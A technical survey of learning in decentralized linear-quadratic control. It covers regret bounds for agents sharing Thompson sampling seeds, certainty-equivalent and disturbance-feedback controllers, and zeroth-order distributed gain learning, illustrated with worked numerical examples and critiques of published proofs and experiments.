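Agent 2 knows system 2, so it can compute its private gain $\tilde K_2$ before the run starts. It never sees $u_1$, but the shared computation lets it work out $K_1\bar x$ without receiving a message.

In the earlier constructed example with two separate systems and cost $x_1^2+x_2^2+1.8\,x_1x_2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, if both copies return the estimate $a_1 = 1.1$ when the true value is 1, the gains are $K_1 = (-0.583, -0.213)$ and $K_2 = (-0.234, -0.504)$. With $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $\check x_2 = 0$, agent 1 applies $-1.166$. Agent 2 applies $-0.468$ as its part of the plan and $-0.618$ as its correction, and both agents set $\check x_2$ to $-0.468$. The estimate is wrong, but the agents agree on it and on the planned inputs. If agent 2's copy had returned 1 instead, agent 2 would have set $\check x_2$ to $-0.454$, and the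 agents would have planned their next inputs from different states.

### Equal inputs must give equal outputs

The method works only if two copies of the learning algorithm always return the same estimate when given the same time and state. Asghari and colleagues state this as an assumption and explain how to satisfy it. With Thompson sampling, the agents use the same random seed. With an optimistic algorithm, which searches for the plausible system with the lowest cost, they agree in advance how to choose among equally good solutions.

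Such ties can arise only in the choice of a model. Once the agents have the same model, they compute the same gain, because the Riccati equation has one solution. Other control problems can have more than one optimal rule. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) describes a very large team with two possible states and two optimal rules. If all agents follow the same rule, the cost is zero. If they don't coordinate, a quarter of them are in one state and three quarters in the other at every step, and the cost is above zero.

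A shared seed may not be enough in practice. Ouyang and colleagues trigger a new draw when a determinant reaches a threshold, and two processors that round differently could reach that threshold at different steps. Restarting the generator from the episode number would limit the mismatch, since both agents would then turn the same random numbers into nearly the same draw. If the agents instead use certainty equivalence with exploration noise, they also need to generate that noise from a shared seed, because agent 2 has to know agent 1's input.

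Separate draws can also be an advantage. In *Society of Agents*, Chen, Dong and colleagues study agents that learn about the same environment at the same time and pool their experience. Each agent draws its own candidate from the joint distribution, and the variety helps the group explore. Unlike a team with a shared cost, these agents don't have to coordinate their actions.

### Splitting the regret

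The private error $e = x_2 - \check x_2$ is the part of system 2's state that agent 1 cannot predict. The estimate of system 1 affects $x_2$ and $\check x_2$ equally, so it cancels out of their difference. However badly the agents are learning system 1, the private error behaves exactly as it would in a team that knew everything. If $\Sigma$ is its long-run covariance and $D = Q_{22} + \tilde K_2'R_{22}\tilde K_2$ is its cost matrix, the best average cost splits in two:

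$$J = J_{\text{imaginary}} + \operatorname{tr}(D\Sigma).$$

In the constructed example, this is $3.115 = 1.497 + 1.618$.

To split the regret in the same way, substitute $x_2 = \check x_2 + e$ into the real cost. The regret then has three parts:

$$\text{Regret} = \text{Regret}_{\text{imaginary}} + \sum_t\big(e'De - \operatorname{tr}(D\Sigma)\big) + 2\sum_t \bar x'\big(Q_{\cdot 2} + K'R_{\cdot 2}\tilde K_2\big)e.$$

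Here $Q_{\cdot 2}$ and $R_{\cdot 2}$ are the columns that belong to system 2. The middle sum adds up random deviations from an average. Since $e$ forgets its past at a geometric rate, deviations far apart in time are nearly independent and the sum is of order $\sqrt T$. The theorem of Asghari and colleagues accordingly states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret} \le \text{Regret}_{\text{imaginary}} + C\log(1/\delta)\sqrt T,$$

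for a constant $C$ that depends only on system 2 and its costs. In the constructed example, their formula for the constant gives a bound of about $29\sqrt T$ at 95% confidence. The middle sum itself exceeds about $4.4\sqrt T$ only 5% of the time.

The published proof omits the last sum. It treats the real cost as equal, at every step, to the imaginary cost plus $e'De$, which is not true in general. In the constructed example with the true coefficients, when $x_1 = 2$ and $\check x_2 = 0$, the real cost of the step is 10.74 if $x_2 = 1$ and 2.42 if $x_2 = -1$. The imaginary cost plus $e'De$ is 6.58 in both cases, which is the average of the two real costs. The gap looks repairable because the private error is independent of the imaginary state and has mean zero. The omitted sum therefore also has mean zero, and it is of order $\sqrt T$ as long as the imaginary state stays bounded on average.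 The repair would change the constant in the theorem but not the rate.

*Regret Analysis for Learning in a Multi-Agent Linear-Quadratic Control Problem* (Asghari, Gagrani and Nayyar, 2020) avoids the difficulty by working with expected regret, for which the omitted products vanish exactly. The paper also shows that the private error never adds to expected regret, because the error starts at zero and its covariance rises towards $\Sigma$, so its expected cost is always at or below its long-run level. In the constructed example, the private error lowers expected regret by about 1.9 in total. The term of order $\sqrt T$ in the two-agent theorem is therefore random variation, favourable or unfavourable, that a fully informed team would also face, and learning adds to regret only in the imaginary problem.

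Any single-agent algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on the imaginary problem now gives a team algorithm with the same rate. Asghari and colleagues name several, some optimistic and some based on Thompson sampling. However, single-agent theorems usually assume noise in every state variable, and the imaginary system 2 has none. The rate is still plausible because noise reaches every state of the unknown system, which is the only part the agents have to learn, but the single-agent proofs need checking for this case.

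### What the simulations test

Asghari and colleagues tested the two-agent algorithm on systems with three states and three inputs each. In system 1, the matrix $A_1$ has 1.01 on the diagonal, 0.01 directly above and below it, and 0 elsewhere. $A_2$, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $R$ are identity matrices, and $Q$ is 0.001 times the identity matrix.

Without control, system 1 is slightly unstable, and since the cost on states is a thousand times smaller than the cost on inputs, the best controller uses small inputs. Averaged over 100 runs, regret grew like $\sqrt T$ whether the agents shared a seed or used arbitrary seeds.

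The second result does not show that the shared seed is unnecessary. Neither system affects the other, and here $Q$ and $R$ have no cross terms between them. The joint gain therefore splits into one block for each system, and agent 2's input does not depend on what it believes about system 1, so two agents with different seeds act exactly as they would with the same seed.

The three-agent experiment of Asghari, Gagrani and Nayyar is a better test because the best inputs for agents 2 and 3 do depend on the unknown coefficients. Agent 1's state and input affect all three systems, while agents 2 and 3 each affect only their own. All three agents see the state of system 1, the only unknown system. System 1 is the same as before, and the other two have one state and one input each. The sum of the first and third components of both $x_1$ and $u_1$ enters system 2, and the sum of the second and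 third enters system 3. Over 50 runs, regret again grew like $\sqrt T$ with both kinds of seed.

A rough argument supports this encouraging result. The loss from a small disagreement grows with its square, like the loss from a small estimation error. As data accumulate, separate draws from nearly equal distributions approach each other about as fast as each approaches the truth. Disagreement should then multiply the regret by a constant without changing its growth rate. The argument would fail in cases like the one with a single working input, where a false belief persists no matter how much data is collected. There appears to be no theorem that separates the two situations.

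### More agents and whole-system models

The construction extends to $N$ agents if the agents with unknown systems send their states to everyone. The imaginary state contains the real states of the unknown systems and a computed estimate for each of the others. Every agent computes all the estimates, and each agent with a known system adds a private correction. The bound gains one private term for each agent with a known system. If there are two agents and both systems are unknown, both must send their states, so no private error remains and the team's regret equals that of a single agent.

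Asghari, Gagrani and Nayyar obtain expected regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for one unknown system and any number of known ones. Each agent separately runs Thompson sampling on the unknown system. The regret is averaged over the starting distribution, and they assume that the best gain for any candidate system keeps every other candidate stable.

They also explain how different seeds lead to lasting disagreement. Even if the agents start from the same distribution, their first draws may differ, and so may their gains. Each agent updates its distribution with the value of $u_1$ that its own gain implies, so the distributions drift apart as well. The drift looks avoidable in their model because agents 2 and 3 know agent 1's past inputs. If the agents used these recorded inputs instead, they would all have the same data and the same distribution, and only their draws would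 differ. The proof doesn't need this because it assumes a common seed.

Gagrani and Nayyar's *Thompson Sampling for Some Decentralized Control Problems* (2018) presents an earlier algorithm that also lets every agent sample separately. According to *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Control* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019), this algorithm has a finite-time guarantee, but each agent has to store and update a model of the whole system, which may be too much in a large network.

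The memory each agent needs depends on the network's size and on what the agents know about its structure. Suppose each of $N$ agents has one state and one input, and any agent may affect any other. The model then has $2N^2$ coefficients, and least squares also needs a $2N \times 2N$ matrix. For 100 agents, this is 60,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte per agent, which an ordinary computer can easily store. For 100,000 agents, it is about 480 gigabytes per agent. If the agents know that their systems do not affect one another, 100 agents need to store only about 600 numbers each, although every agent still has to solve a Riccati equation for the joint system.

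Even in the small experiment above, each agent's algorithm estimated 72 coefficients, although only 18 were unknown. Li and colleagues use no model, so each agent stores only its own gain. In the mean-field teams of Gagrani and colleagues, a coordinator does the sampling and the agents' symmetry keeps the model small.

### When the copies come apart

Asghari and colleagues assume that agent 1's state arrives exactly, on time and at every step. If one message is lost, agent 2 has a gap in its data, and the two copies no longer receive equal inputs. In the constructed example, a difference between the agents' values of $\check x_2$ halves at every step once both use the same estimate of system 1 again. A difference between their records of system 1 does not correct itself in this way.

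The simplest remedy is for agent 1 to send its estimate as well as its data. Agent 1 can run the algorithm without any message from agent 2, so agent 2 can copy the estimate whenever a message gets through. In the three-agent experiment, the mean and covariance of the distribution over system 1 contain 39 distinct numbers. Agent 1 could also send each new draw, which has 18 numbers, and the agents would then need no common seed. If each episode is one step longer than the last, a run of 10,000 steps has about 140 episodes, so sending the draws would add about 2,500 numbers to the 30,000 already needed for the states. This scheme is a suggestion and has no regret analysis yet. Asghari and colleagues take their formula for known coefficients from a 2018 paper on controllers with unreliable communication, but there appears to be no corresponding result for agents that are still learning.

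A delay causes a different problem. If agent 2 receives $x_1$ one step late, agent 1 knows something about its own system that agent 2 does not, and it should add a private correction. The best gain for that correction and the common estimate of $x_1$ both depend on the unknown coefficients. The private error therefore depends on how well the agents have learned, and the regret no longer splits cleanly.

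Ye and colleagues allow for delays, but their agents all get the same estimate from the central agent of the first phase. In the second phase, each agent uses that estimate to work out past disturbances from the states it has received. Ye and colleagues leave removing the central agent to future work, and note that methods for known systems typically need the whole model too.

Two papers allow the estimates to differ. In *Regret Analysis of Distributed Online LQR Control for Unknown LTI Systems*, each agent forms its own estimate during an exploration stage and then optimises its controller within limits set by that estimate. The paper's regret bound implies that the agents reach consensus over time. *Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control for LTI Systems with Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) covers disturbances that need not be random. The agents add independent noise to a linear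 controller and estimate the system jointly over a network. Each agent then uses its own estimate to reconstruct the disturbances and improve its controller, so the agents are in effect optimising slightly different costs. Each agent's regret still grows more slowly than $T$. In both papers, the agents keep exchanging information, which limits how much their controllers can differ.

*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (Cohen, He and Wang, 2026) also analyzes learners with different starting beliefs, but its learners compete. It considers $N$ players in continuous time whose systems share one unknown matrix. Each player sees only its own state, starts from its own normal distribution over the matrix, and exchanges no private data. When each player runs Thompson sampling separately, its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, regardless of the number of players, and the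 resulting strategies form an equilibrium.

The players don't need a common estimate, for two reasons. Each player learns the shared matrix from its own state. Its best rule also depends only on that state and on the long-run behaviour of the others, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do at a given moment. The second reason doesn't apply to the team studied by Asghari and colleagues, where agent 1 has to predict agent 2's next input from $\check x_2$. A team whose agents start with different beliefs can set a common starting distribution before the run. If it can't, it should at least record the actual inputs, because the effect of the starting beliefs then fades as data accumulate.

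## Turning the estimated model into local controllers

Once the agents share an estimate of $A$ and $B$, each needs a control rule that uses only the information it has. Unlike a single agent that sees the whole state, agents with partial or delayed information usually need memory as well as gains, and they update that memory using the same estimated model. Estimation errors therefore affect their actions through both the gains and the memory.

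### Two agents with a one-step delay

A constructed example shows both effects. Two systems influence each other:

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5\,x_1(t) + 0.4\,x_2(t) + u_1(t) + w_1(t),$$
$$x_2(t+1) = 0.4\,x_1(t) + 0.5\,x_2(t) + u_2(t) + w_2(t).$$

The noise has variance 1 and the cost is $x_1^2+x_2^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$. Each agent sees its own state without delay and the other's state one step late, and never sees the other's input. Data travel between the agents as fast as the effects of their inputs, so the information structure is partially nested.

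If the agents know the coefficients, the best controller splits the state into two parts. The first, $z(t) = A\,x(t-1) + B\,u(t-1)$, is what both agents could predict from the previous step. The second, $e(t) = x(t) - z(t)$, is the newest disturbance, and agent $i$ knows only its own entry $e_i$. The rule for agent 1 is

$$u_1 = -0.294\,z_1 - 0.244\,z_2 - 0.320\,e_1,$$

and agent 2's rule mirrors it. The average cost is 2.753, compared with 2.489 without the delay.

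Agent 2 goes through these steps at time $t$:

1. It receives $x_1(t-1)$ and subtracts $z_1(t-1)$, which gives the disturbance that agent 1 saw one step earlier.
2. It puts that disturbance into agent 1's rule and so works out $u_1(t-1)$.
3. It computes $z(t)$ from the previous states and inputs.
4. It subtracts $z_2(t)$ from $x_2(t)$, which gives the new disturbance in its own system, and applies its rule.

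With estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, the same steps give a reconstructed disturbance

$$\hat w(t-1) = w(t-1) + (A-\hat A)\,x(t-1) + (B-\hat B)\,u(t-1).$$

Suppose both agents estimate the coupling as 0.3 when it is actually 0.4. Both states start at zero, and the only disturbance, of size 1, hits system 1 at the first step. Two steps after the start, the agents have the following values.

| Quantity at $t=2$ | Correct model | Coupling believed to be 0.3 |
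|---|---|---|
| States $x_1, x_2$ | 0.180, 0.400 | 0.204, 0.400 |
| Shared prediction $z_1, z_2$ | 0.180, 0.400 | 0.204, 0.300 |
| Disturbance agent 2 finds in its own system | 0 | 0.100 |
| Inputs $u_1, u_2$ | −0.150, −0.161 | −0.112, −0.151 |

Agent 2 infers a disturbance that never occurred. Agent 1 expects $x_2$ to be 0.3 and learns only one step later that this is wrong. The two parts always add up to the real state, because each agent computes the second part by subtracting the first from that state. The wrong model assigns some of the state to the wrong part, but this error does not accumulate.

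### Designing the controller from one run

*On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Ye, Zhu and Gupta, 2021) extends this scheme to networks. It starts from the optimal controller for known coefficients, which keeps one internal state for each group of agents that can share knowledge of a disturbance. The example has three groups: agent 1 alone, agent 2 alone, and both together. A network of $p$ agents has at most $p^2-p+1$ groups, or 91 for ten agents.

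The agents first apply independent random inputs for $N$ steps. Regularised least squares on this single run then gives $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, with error of order $1/\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors. The agents then solve the Riccati-type equations for all groups as if the estimates were exact, and use the reconstructed disturbances to update the internal states. Each agent can do this with the delayed states it already receives.

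The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a system that is stable without control, known costs and a known communication graph. A link must also carry data with a delay of at most one step wherever one system directly affects another. If the errors in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

$$\hat J - J^* \le C\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat J$ is the average cost of the learned controller and $J^*$ is the best cost under the same information structure. With high probability, the loss is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, again up to logarithmic factors.

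The theorem's rate is more useful than its constants. In the constructed example, the theorem applies only when the estimation error is at most about $10^{-17}$, which no experiment could achieve.

### Is the linear loss real?

For a single agent that sees the state, Mania and colleagues proved that the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, or $1/N$. Ye, Zhu and Gupta left open whether their rate could be improved to match this one.

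As in the single-agent case, balancing exploration against a linear loss gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while a quadratic loss allows regret of order $\sqrt T$.

The linear rate looks like an artefact of the proof. Every estimate near the truth produces a controller that respects the information structure, so none can cost less than the optimum $J^*$. The cost is therefore lowest at the true coefficients, and because it varies smoothly with the estimates as long as the controlled system is stable, its slope there must be zero. For small errors, the loss then grows with the square of the error. This argument is an inference and appears in neither of this section's two main papers.

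The constructed example agrees with it. The table gives the exact long-run loss when both agents misjudge the coupling.

| Believed coupling (true value 0.4) | Error | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0046 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0170 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0573 |

The first doubling of the error multiplies the loss by about 3.7 and the second by about 3.4, whereas linear growth would give a factor of 2 each time. As the error shrinks, the loss approaches twice the square of the error.

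The proof gets a bound that is linear in $\varepsilon$ instead of quadratic because of how it compares two controllers with the same estimated gains, one using true disturbances and the other reconstructed ones. It bounds the difference in cost by the difference in their states and inputs, which is of order $\varepsilon$, and so doesn't use the fact that first-order terms cancel at the optimum. A single agent that sees only noisy outputs also needs an internal state built from the estimated model, and *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* recalls that its loss is still quadratic near the truth, so the internal states are not the obstacle either.

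Ye, Zhu and Gupta instead concluded from an experiment that the linear bound can be tight for some systems. They generated a random three-agent system, varied $N$ from 20 to 280 and averaged 100 runs, and found that the estimation error and the loss fell in a similar pattern. This is weak evidence because the paper compares the shapes of the curves without fitting a rate. Under a linear law the loss would fall by a factor of about 3.7 over this range, and under a square law by about 14. The errors at $N=20$ are also too large for either law to apply reliably.

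The measured costs are also noisy because each comes from a simulation of 2,000 steps. In the constructed two-agent example, the average over one such run typically differs from the long-run value by about 0.07, which is more than the loss from an error of 0.2.

### Writing the controller in terms of disturbances

Ye and colleagues reached regret of order $\sqrt T$ in 2022 with a different method. The agents keep adjusting their control rules while the system runs, rather than committing to the controller computed from the estimate. This is much easier if the cost is convex in the quantities being adjusted.

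The cost is not convex in the gains. In another constructed example, two agents both observe the two states of the system $x(t+1) = u(t) + w(t)$. If agent 1 applies $10\,x_2$ and agent 2 does nothing, the state stays bounded. The same is true with the roles reversed. But if the two rules are averaged, each agent applies five times the other's state, and the state grows fivefold at every step.

Ye and colleagues therefore use a disturbance-feedback controller, which computes the input directly from past disturbances:

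$$u(t) = \sum_{s}\sum_{k=1}^{h} M_s^{[k]}\,\eta_s(t-k).$$

Here $s$ indexes the groups of agents, $\eta_s$ contains the disturbances group $s$ can use, $M_s^{[k]}$ is a matrix of weights, and $h$ is the number of past steps the controller uses. The formula omits the bookkeeping that places each group's output in the joint input. The disturbances do not depend on the weights, so the inputs and states are linear in the weights, and a quadratic cost is convex in them. In the example above, the two rules become $u_1 = 10\,w_2(t-1)$ and $u_2 = 10\,w_1(t-1)$. With a cost of $x_1^2+x_2^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, each rule has an expected cost of 202 per step, while the average of the two rules has an expected cost of 102.

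The information structure only determines which weights exist, so the set of allowed weights stays convex. The optimal controller for a partially nested structure has this form if $h$ is unlimited. Its weights shrink geometrically with age, so dropping weights older than $h$ steps reduces performance only slightly.

Making the problem convex requires more parameters. In the two-agent example with the delay, the optimal controller has six gains, while the disturbance form has six weights for every step of memory. For $T = 10^6$, the theorem's formula sets $h$ to at least about 550 steps, or about 3,300 weights. The optimal controller's weights are already negligible after ten steps or so, but the formula also allows for the slower decay of the uncontrolled system. *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* instead uses weights on a few fixed filters of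 the past disturbances, which helps most when the effects of disturbances fade slowly. It assumes that the agents know the dynamics.

### Updating the weights while the system runs

Ye and colleagues begin with about $\sqrt T$ steps of random inputs, which leaves an estimation error of order $T^{-1/4}$. Each agent then does the following at every step.

1. It reconstructs the disturbances from the states that have reached it.
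2. It computes its input from its current weights.
3. It uses the estimated model to calculate how the cost would have changed with the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The third step is online convex optimisation: the learner chooses a point, then finds out the cost function, then moves. Two features complicate it here. The first is memory. The present state still carries the effects of earlier inputs, so the cost depends on the weights used over the last $h$ steps:

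$$x(t) \approx \sum_{k=t-h}^{t-1} \hat A^{\,t-k-1}\big(\hat w(k) + \hat B\,u(k)\big).$$

The agents compute the gradient as if they had always used the current weights. They shrink the step size in proportion to $1/t$, so the weights change more and more slowly and this approximation adds only a logarithmic term to regret.

The other complication is that a disturbance can take up to $D$ steps to reach every agent that needs it, so the agents at time $t$ use the gradient from time $t-D$. Agents that share weights compute the same updates from the same delayed data, so their copies of the weights match.

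The noise and the positive cost on inputs make the average cost strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Strong convexity keeps the regret of the updates logarithmic. It also offsets the term linear in the estimation error $\varepsilon$, so the error adds regret proportional to $\varepsilon^2T$.

| Source of regret | Order, up to logarithmic factors |
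|---|---|
| Random inputs in the first phase | $\sqrt T$ |
| Forgetting disturbances older than $h$ steps | constant |
| Updating the weights with memory and delay | constant |
| Estimation error, $\varepsilon^2T$ with $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

The total expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Whether the same bound also holds with high probability is open. To limit the damage from rare, extreme noise, an agent applies zero input for the rest of the run once its state or planned input exceeds a set threshold.

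The $\varepsilon^2T$ term is further evidence that information constraints do not force a linear loss. It leaves open whether the 2021 controller can avoid one, because the weights here keep adapting to the data.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes a stable system, because the state of an unstable one could become very large while the agents apply random inputs. A state that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. If the agents know a stabilising gain that respects the information structure, they can add the learned input to its output, and the proof still holds with $A+BK$ in place of $A$. If they don't, Ye and colleagues suggest a preliminary phase to find one, which adds regret that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

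Any two linked agents must also be able to reach each other in both directions, possibly through other agents, and the cost may not connect groups that exchange no data. The first condition excludes the one-way link studied by Asghari and colleagues, although the 2021 design allows such links.

For information structures that are not partially nested, Ye and colleagues compare their learners with the best disturbance-feedback controller that has the same memory and information limits. Regret is again of order $\sqrt T$, but this benchmark is weaker because a nonlinear controller that signals through the state could do better.

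### The experiments

Ye and colleagues tested their method on a random three-agent system with $\sqrt T$ identification steps. Over ten runs, regret divided by $\sqrt T\log T$ was flat from about $T = 300$, as the theorem predicts. They also compared the method with the 2021 certainty-equivalent controller on the same system, averaging five runs.

| Horizon $T$ | Regret with online updates | Regret with the 2021 controller |
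|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,270 | 3,160 |
| 500 | 5,890 | 6,800 |
| 1,000 | 8,660 | 11,100 |

The online method had lower regret at all ten horizons tested. The margin is modest, and with five runs the results are very noisy. For example, the online method's regret was lower at $T=600$ than at $T=500$.

A third test removed links from the network one at a time. Ye and colleagues report that the full, partially nested network tended to have the lowest cost and the sparsest network the highest. Their results hardly support this, since the full network had the lowest cost at three of the ten horizons and the highest at four. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a link affects the cost.

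### Who runs the estimation

In both methods, a central agent estimates the model in the first phase. This does not violate the information structure, because the inputs during that phase are random and do not depend on any agent's observations.

An agent can estimate the coefficients of its own system if it receives the states and inputs of the systems that affect it. To compute its gains, it also needs the other systems' coefficients, because the equations for the gains involve the whole model. In the two-agent example, each agent eventually receives both states. If the agents generate their random inputs from a shared seed, each can run the full least-squares calculation and get the same estimate one step later than a central agent would. The same should work in any network where every state eventually reaches every agent. In sparser networks, the agents would have to pass on estimates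 or data.

*Distributed adaptive estimation for stochastic large regression models* (2026) studies agents that estimate one large model together over a network. It proves that their average prediction regret goes to zero, but leaves using such estimates for control to future work.

The agents also need to know or recompute each other's inputs. Otherwise, the disturbance an agent reconstructs includes the effect of the others' inputs. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, Lazarsfeld et al., 2025) measures how this affects regret for $N$ agents with individual costs on one shared system. The agents know the dynamics and start with stabilising gains, and each adjusts its own disturbance weights. Each agent's regret is measured against its own alternatives, with the others' inputs held fixed. If an agent sees only the state, its regret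 bound is of order $N^2\sqrt T$. If it also sees the combined effect of the others' inputs, the bound falls to order $N\sqrt T$, and under an extra condition on the costs it grows only logarithmically with $N$.

### Noisy outputs and no stabilising controller

Both methods assume that agents see states exactly. If they see only noisy outputs instead, the disturbances cannot be recovered exactly even with the true model. For a single agent, Athrey, Mazhar and colleagues (2023) prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Additive Exploration*, using a method that starts with random inputs and then alternates between re-estimating the model and controlling with added noise. For several agents, *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) gives a dynamic-programming method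 for designing output-based controllers when the information structure is partially nested, but there appears to be no regret bound yet for a team that designs such controllers from an estimated model.

More is known about doing without an initial stabilising controller. Yu, Ho and Wierman (2022), in *Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Networked Systems*, do this for networks with communication delays. They assume a known bound on the disturbances, a known network structure and a bounded set of possible coefficients. Each agent keeps the set of coefficients for its own system that are consistent with the data so far. The agent sends a central point of that set to other agents, and each agent computes its local controller from the models it has received.

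A chosen model is good enough as long as the state stays small. If the state grows, the data rule out that model and the set of possible models shrinks. The total distance the chosen models move is bounded regardless of how long the run lasts, so the state settles. The guarantee holds even if the agents use different, outdated and wrong models. In simulations with three kinds of disturbance, the largest state averaged between 12 and 71, while a method that first identified the system reached about $5\times10^{11}$.

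This method guarantees stability but not near-optimal cost. A natural combination would use it until the agents have a stabilising controller and then switch to the method of Ye and colleagues, but no published analysis covers the switch.

For a single agent, *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) avoids the exponential cost by identifying only the unstable part of the system. The resulting controller can initialize other learning methods. In a network, the controller would also have to respect the information structure, which the method does not ensure.

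*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) examines whether the stabilisation assumption is needed. In one of its examples, control can redistribute a load but cannot change the total, so no rule can drive the whole state to zero. The usual assumption would exclude this system, but low regret is still achievable.

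## Learning each agent's gain directly from observed costs

The controllers in the previous section all start from an estimate of $A$ and $B$. Agents can also learn without a model, by trying slightly different gains and moving towards the ones that lower the cost. This approach is particularly suited to finding the best fixed gain with prescribed zeros, because no Riccati equation gives that gain and even agents that know the system have to search for it.

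### Estimating a gradient from measured costs

In the two-agent example with $x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + w(t)$ and cost $x^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, gains $K_1$ and $K_2$ give the average cost

$$J(K_1,K_2) = \frac{1+K_1^2+K_2^2}{1-(1+K_1+K_2)^2}.$$

At $(-0.6, -0.6)$ the cost is 1.792 and the gradient is $(-2.0, -2.0)$, so both agents should raise their gains towards the optimum of $-0.366$. They cannot compute this gradient without knowing the system, but they can measure costs. They draw a random direction $D$ of length 1, apply the gains $K + rD$ for some small $r$, and use the estimate

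$$\hat g = \frac{n_K}{r}\,J(K+rD)\,D,$$

where $n_K$ is the number of gain entries they can adjust, here two. The table shows two opposite directions with $r = 0.1$.

| Direction $D$ | Measured cost | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.568 | (18.8, 25.1) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 2.146 | (−25.8, −34.3) |
| Average of the two | | (−3.5, −4.6) |

Each estimate is more than ten times as long as the true gradient, and the first has the wrong sign. The method works only because the errors cancel over many random directions, leaving a small bias that vanishes as $r$ shrinks. Agents therefore have to take very small steps and run many trials. The measured costs are also noisy. In this example, the average cost over 300 steps has a standard error of about 0.15, while the two costs in the table differ by 0.58. A smaller $r$ shrinks that difference, so the trials have to be longer.

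Subtracting the two costs would give a much steadier estimate if both trials had the same noise. Furieri, Zheng and Kamgarpour (2019) observe in *Learning the Globally Optimal Distributed LQ Regulator* that in many control applications nobody can control or predict the noise in each measurement, so they analyse the estimate from a single trial.

### The distributed algorithm, line by line

Li and colleagues turn this estimate into an algorithm for $N$ agents. Agent $i$ sees a fixed part of the state, $x_{\mathcal I_i}$, and applies $u_i = K_i x_{\mathcal I_i}$. At each step it observes its own cost $c_i$, which may depend on all agents' states and inputs. The goal is to minimise the average of these costs over all agents. The agents are connected by a communication network and start from a known stabilising gain. Each iteration has five steps.

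1. **Draw a joint direction.** Each agent fills a matrix $V_i$, the same size as its gain, with independent standard normal numbers. To get a joint direction of length 1, the agents must divide by the length of all their matrices together, which none of them knows. Each starts with $q_i = \lVert V_i\rVert^2$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. All the $q_i$ approach the team average, and agent $i$ uses $D_i = V_i/\sqrt{Nq_i}$.
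2. **Perturb the gains.** The system restarts from state zero, and all agents apply $K_i + rD_i$ at the same time.
3. **Average the costs.** For $T_J$ steps, each agent updates an estimate $\mu_i$ of the team's average cost, with weights $W_{ij}$ that are zero for agents it cannot reach directly:

$$\mu_i(t) = \frac{t-1}{t}\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j(t-1) + \frac1t\,c_i(t).$$

4. **Cap the result.** Each agent replaces $\mu_i(T_J)$ with a fixed limit if it exceeds that limit, so that one very bad trial cannot throw the gains far off. Call the result $\hat J_i$.
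5. **Update the gain.** Each agent moves its own gain, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$K_i \leftarrow K_i - \eta\,\frac{n_K}{r}\,\hat J_i\,D_i.$$

Step 3 averages over both time and agents. The average over agents is needed because an agent that followed only its own cost would ignore the harm its gain does to the others. In Step 5, the agents need no further coordination because agent $i$'s part of the gradient estimate contains only the shared cost and its own $D_i$.

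Each agent sends one number per communication round, and it uses the observed state to compute its input but not to learn.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee covers the whole sequence of gains. With probability at least 0.7, every gain the algorithm reaches is stabilising and the squared length of the gradient, averaged over iterations, is at most $\varepsilon$. The gains then come close to a stationary point, where small changes neither raise nor lower the cost to first order. This could be the best gain, a local minimum or a saddle point. The total number of time steps is of order

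$$\frac{n_K^3}{\varepsilon^4}\,\max\Big\{n\beta_0^2,\ \frac{N}{1-\rho_W}\Big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta_0$ is a constant that depends on the system and the starting gain, and $\rho_W$ measures how slowly the agents' averages agree. Doubling the number of gain entries multiplies the required steps by eight, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies them by 16. Two of the three powers of $n_K$ come from the variance of the single-trial estimate, and the third comes from the bias in the measured cost.

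The 0.7 probability of success is low for equipment in use. The proof allows a one-in-five chance that the cost of some gain during learning exceeds ten times the starting cost. Larger constants or repeated runs raise the probability of success, but both add operating time.

### The four-zone building

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated building with four zones, each with its own thermometer and air conditioner. The outdoor temperature is 30°C and the target is 22°C. Each agent learns two numbers, a gain on its own temperature and a constant, so $n_K = 8$. Each agent gives weight 1/2 to its own cost estimate and 1/4 to each of its two neighbours', which halves any disagreement at every step. One trial lasts 300 one-minute steps, and the longest run has 250 iterations.

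The appendix gives a batch size of one, meaning one trial per iteration. Tuning eight numbers therefore takes 75,000 minutes, or about 52 days. As the iterations rise from 50 to 250, the zones settle faster and closer to 22°C. In a second test with a varying outdoor temperature, the learned controllers keep the zones roughly at the target. The paper plots these temperatures but does not compare the learned gains with the best possible ones.

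The theorem would require far longer for these eight numbers. Even the loosest tolerance it allows requires at least 12,800 steps per trial and 1,311 iterations, which is about 32 years. The practical setting is much faster, but the growth of its operating time with $n_K$ is still a concern. A hundred zones would have 200 numbers to tune, 25 times as many, and if operating time grew with the cube of $n_K$, it would exceed 2,000 years. Li and colleagues call the method scalable because the number of steps is polynomial and each agent stores little, but operating time is the harder limit here.

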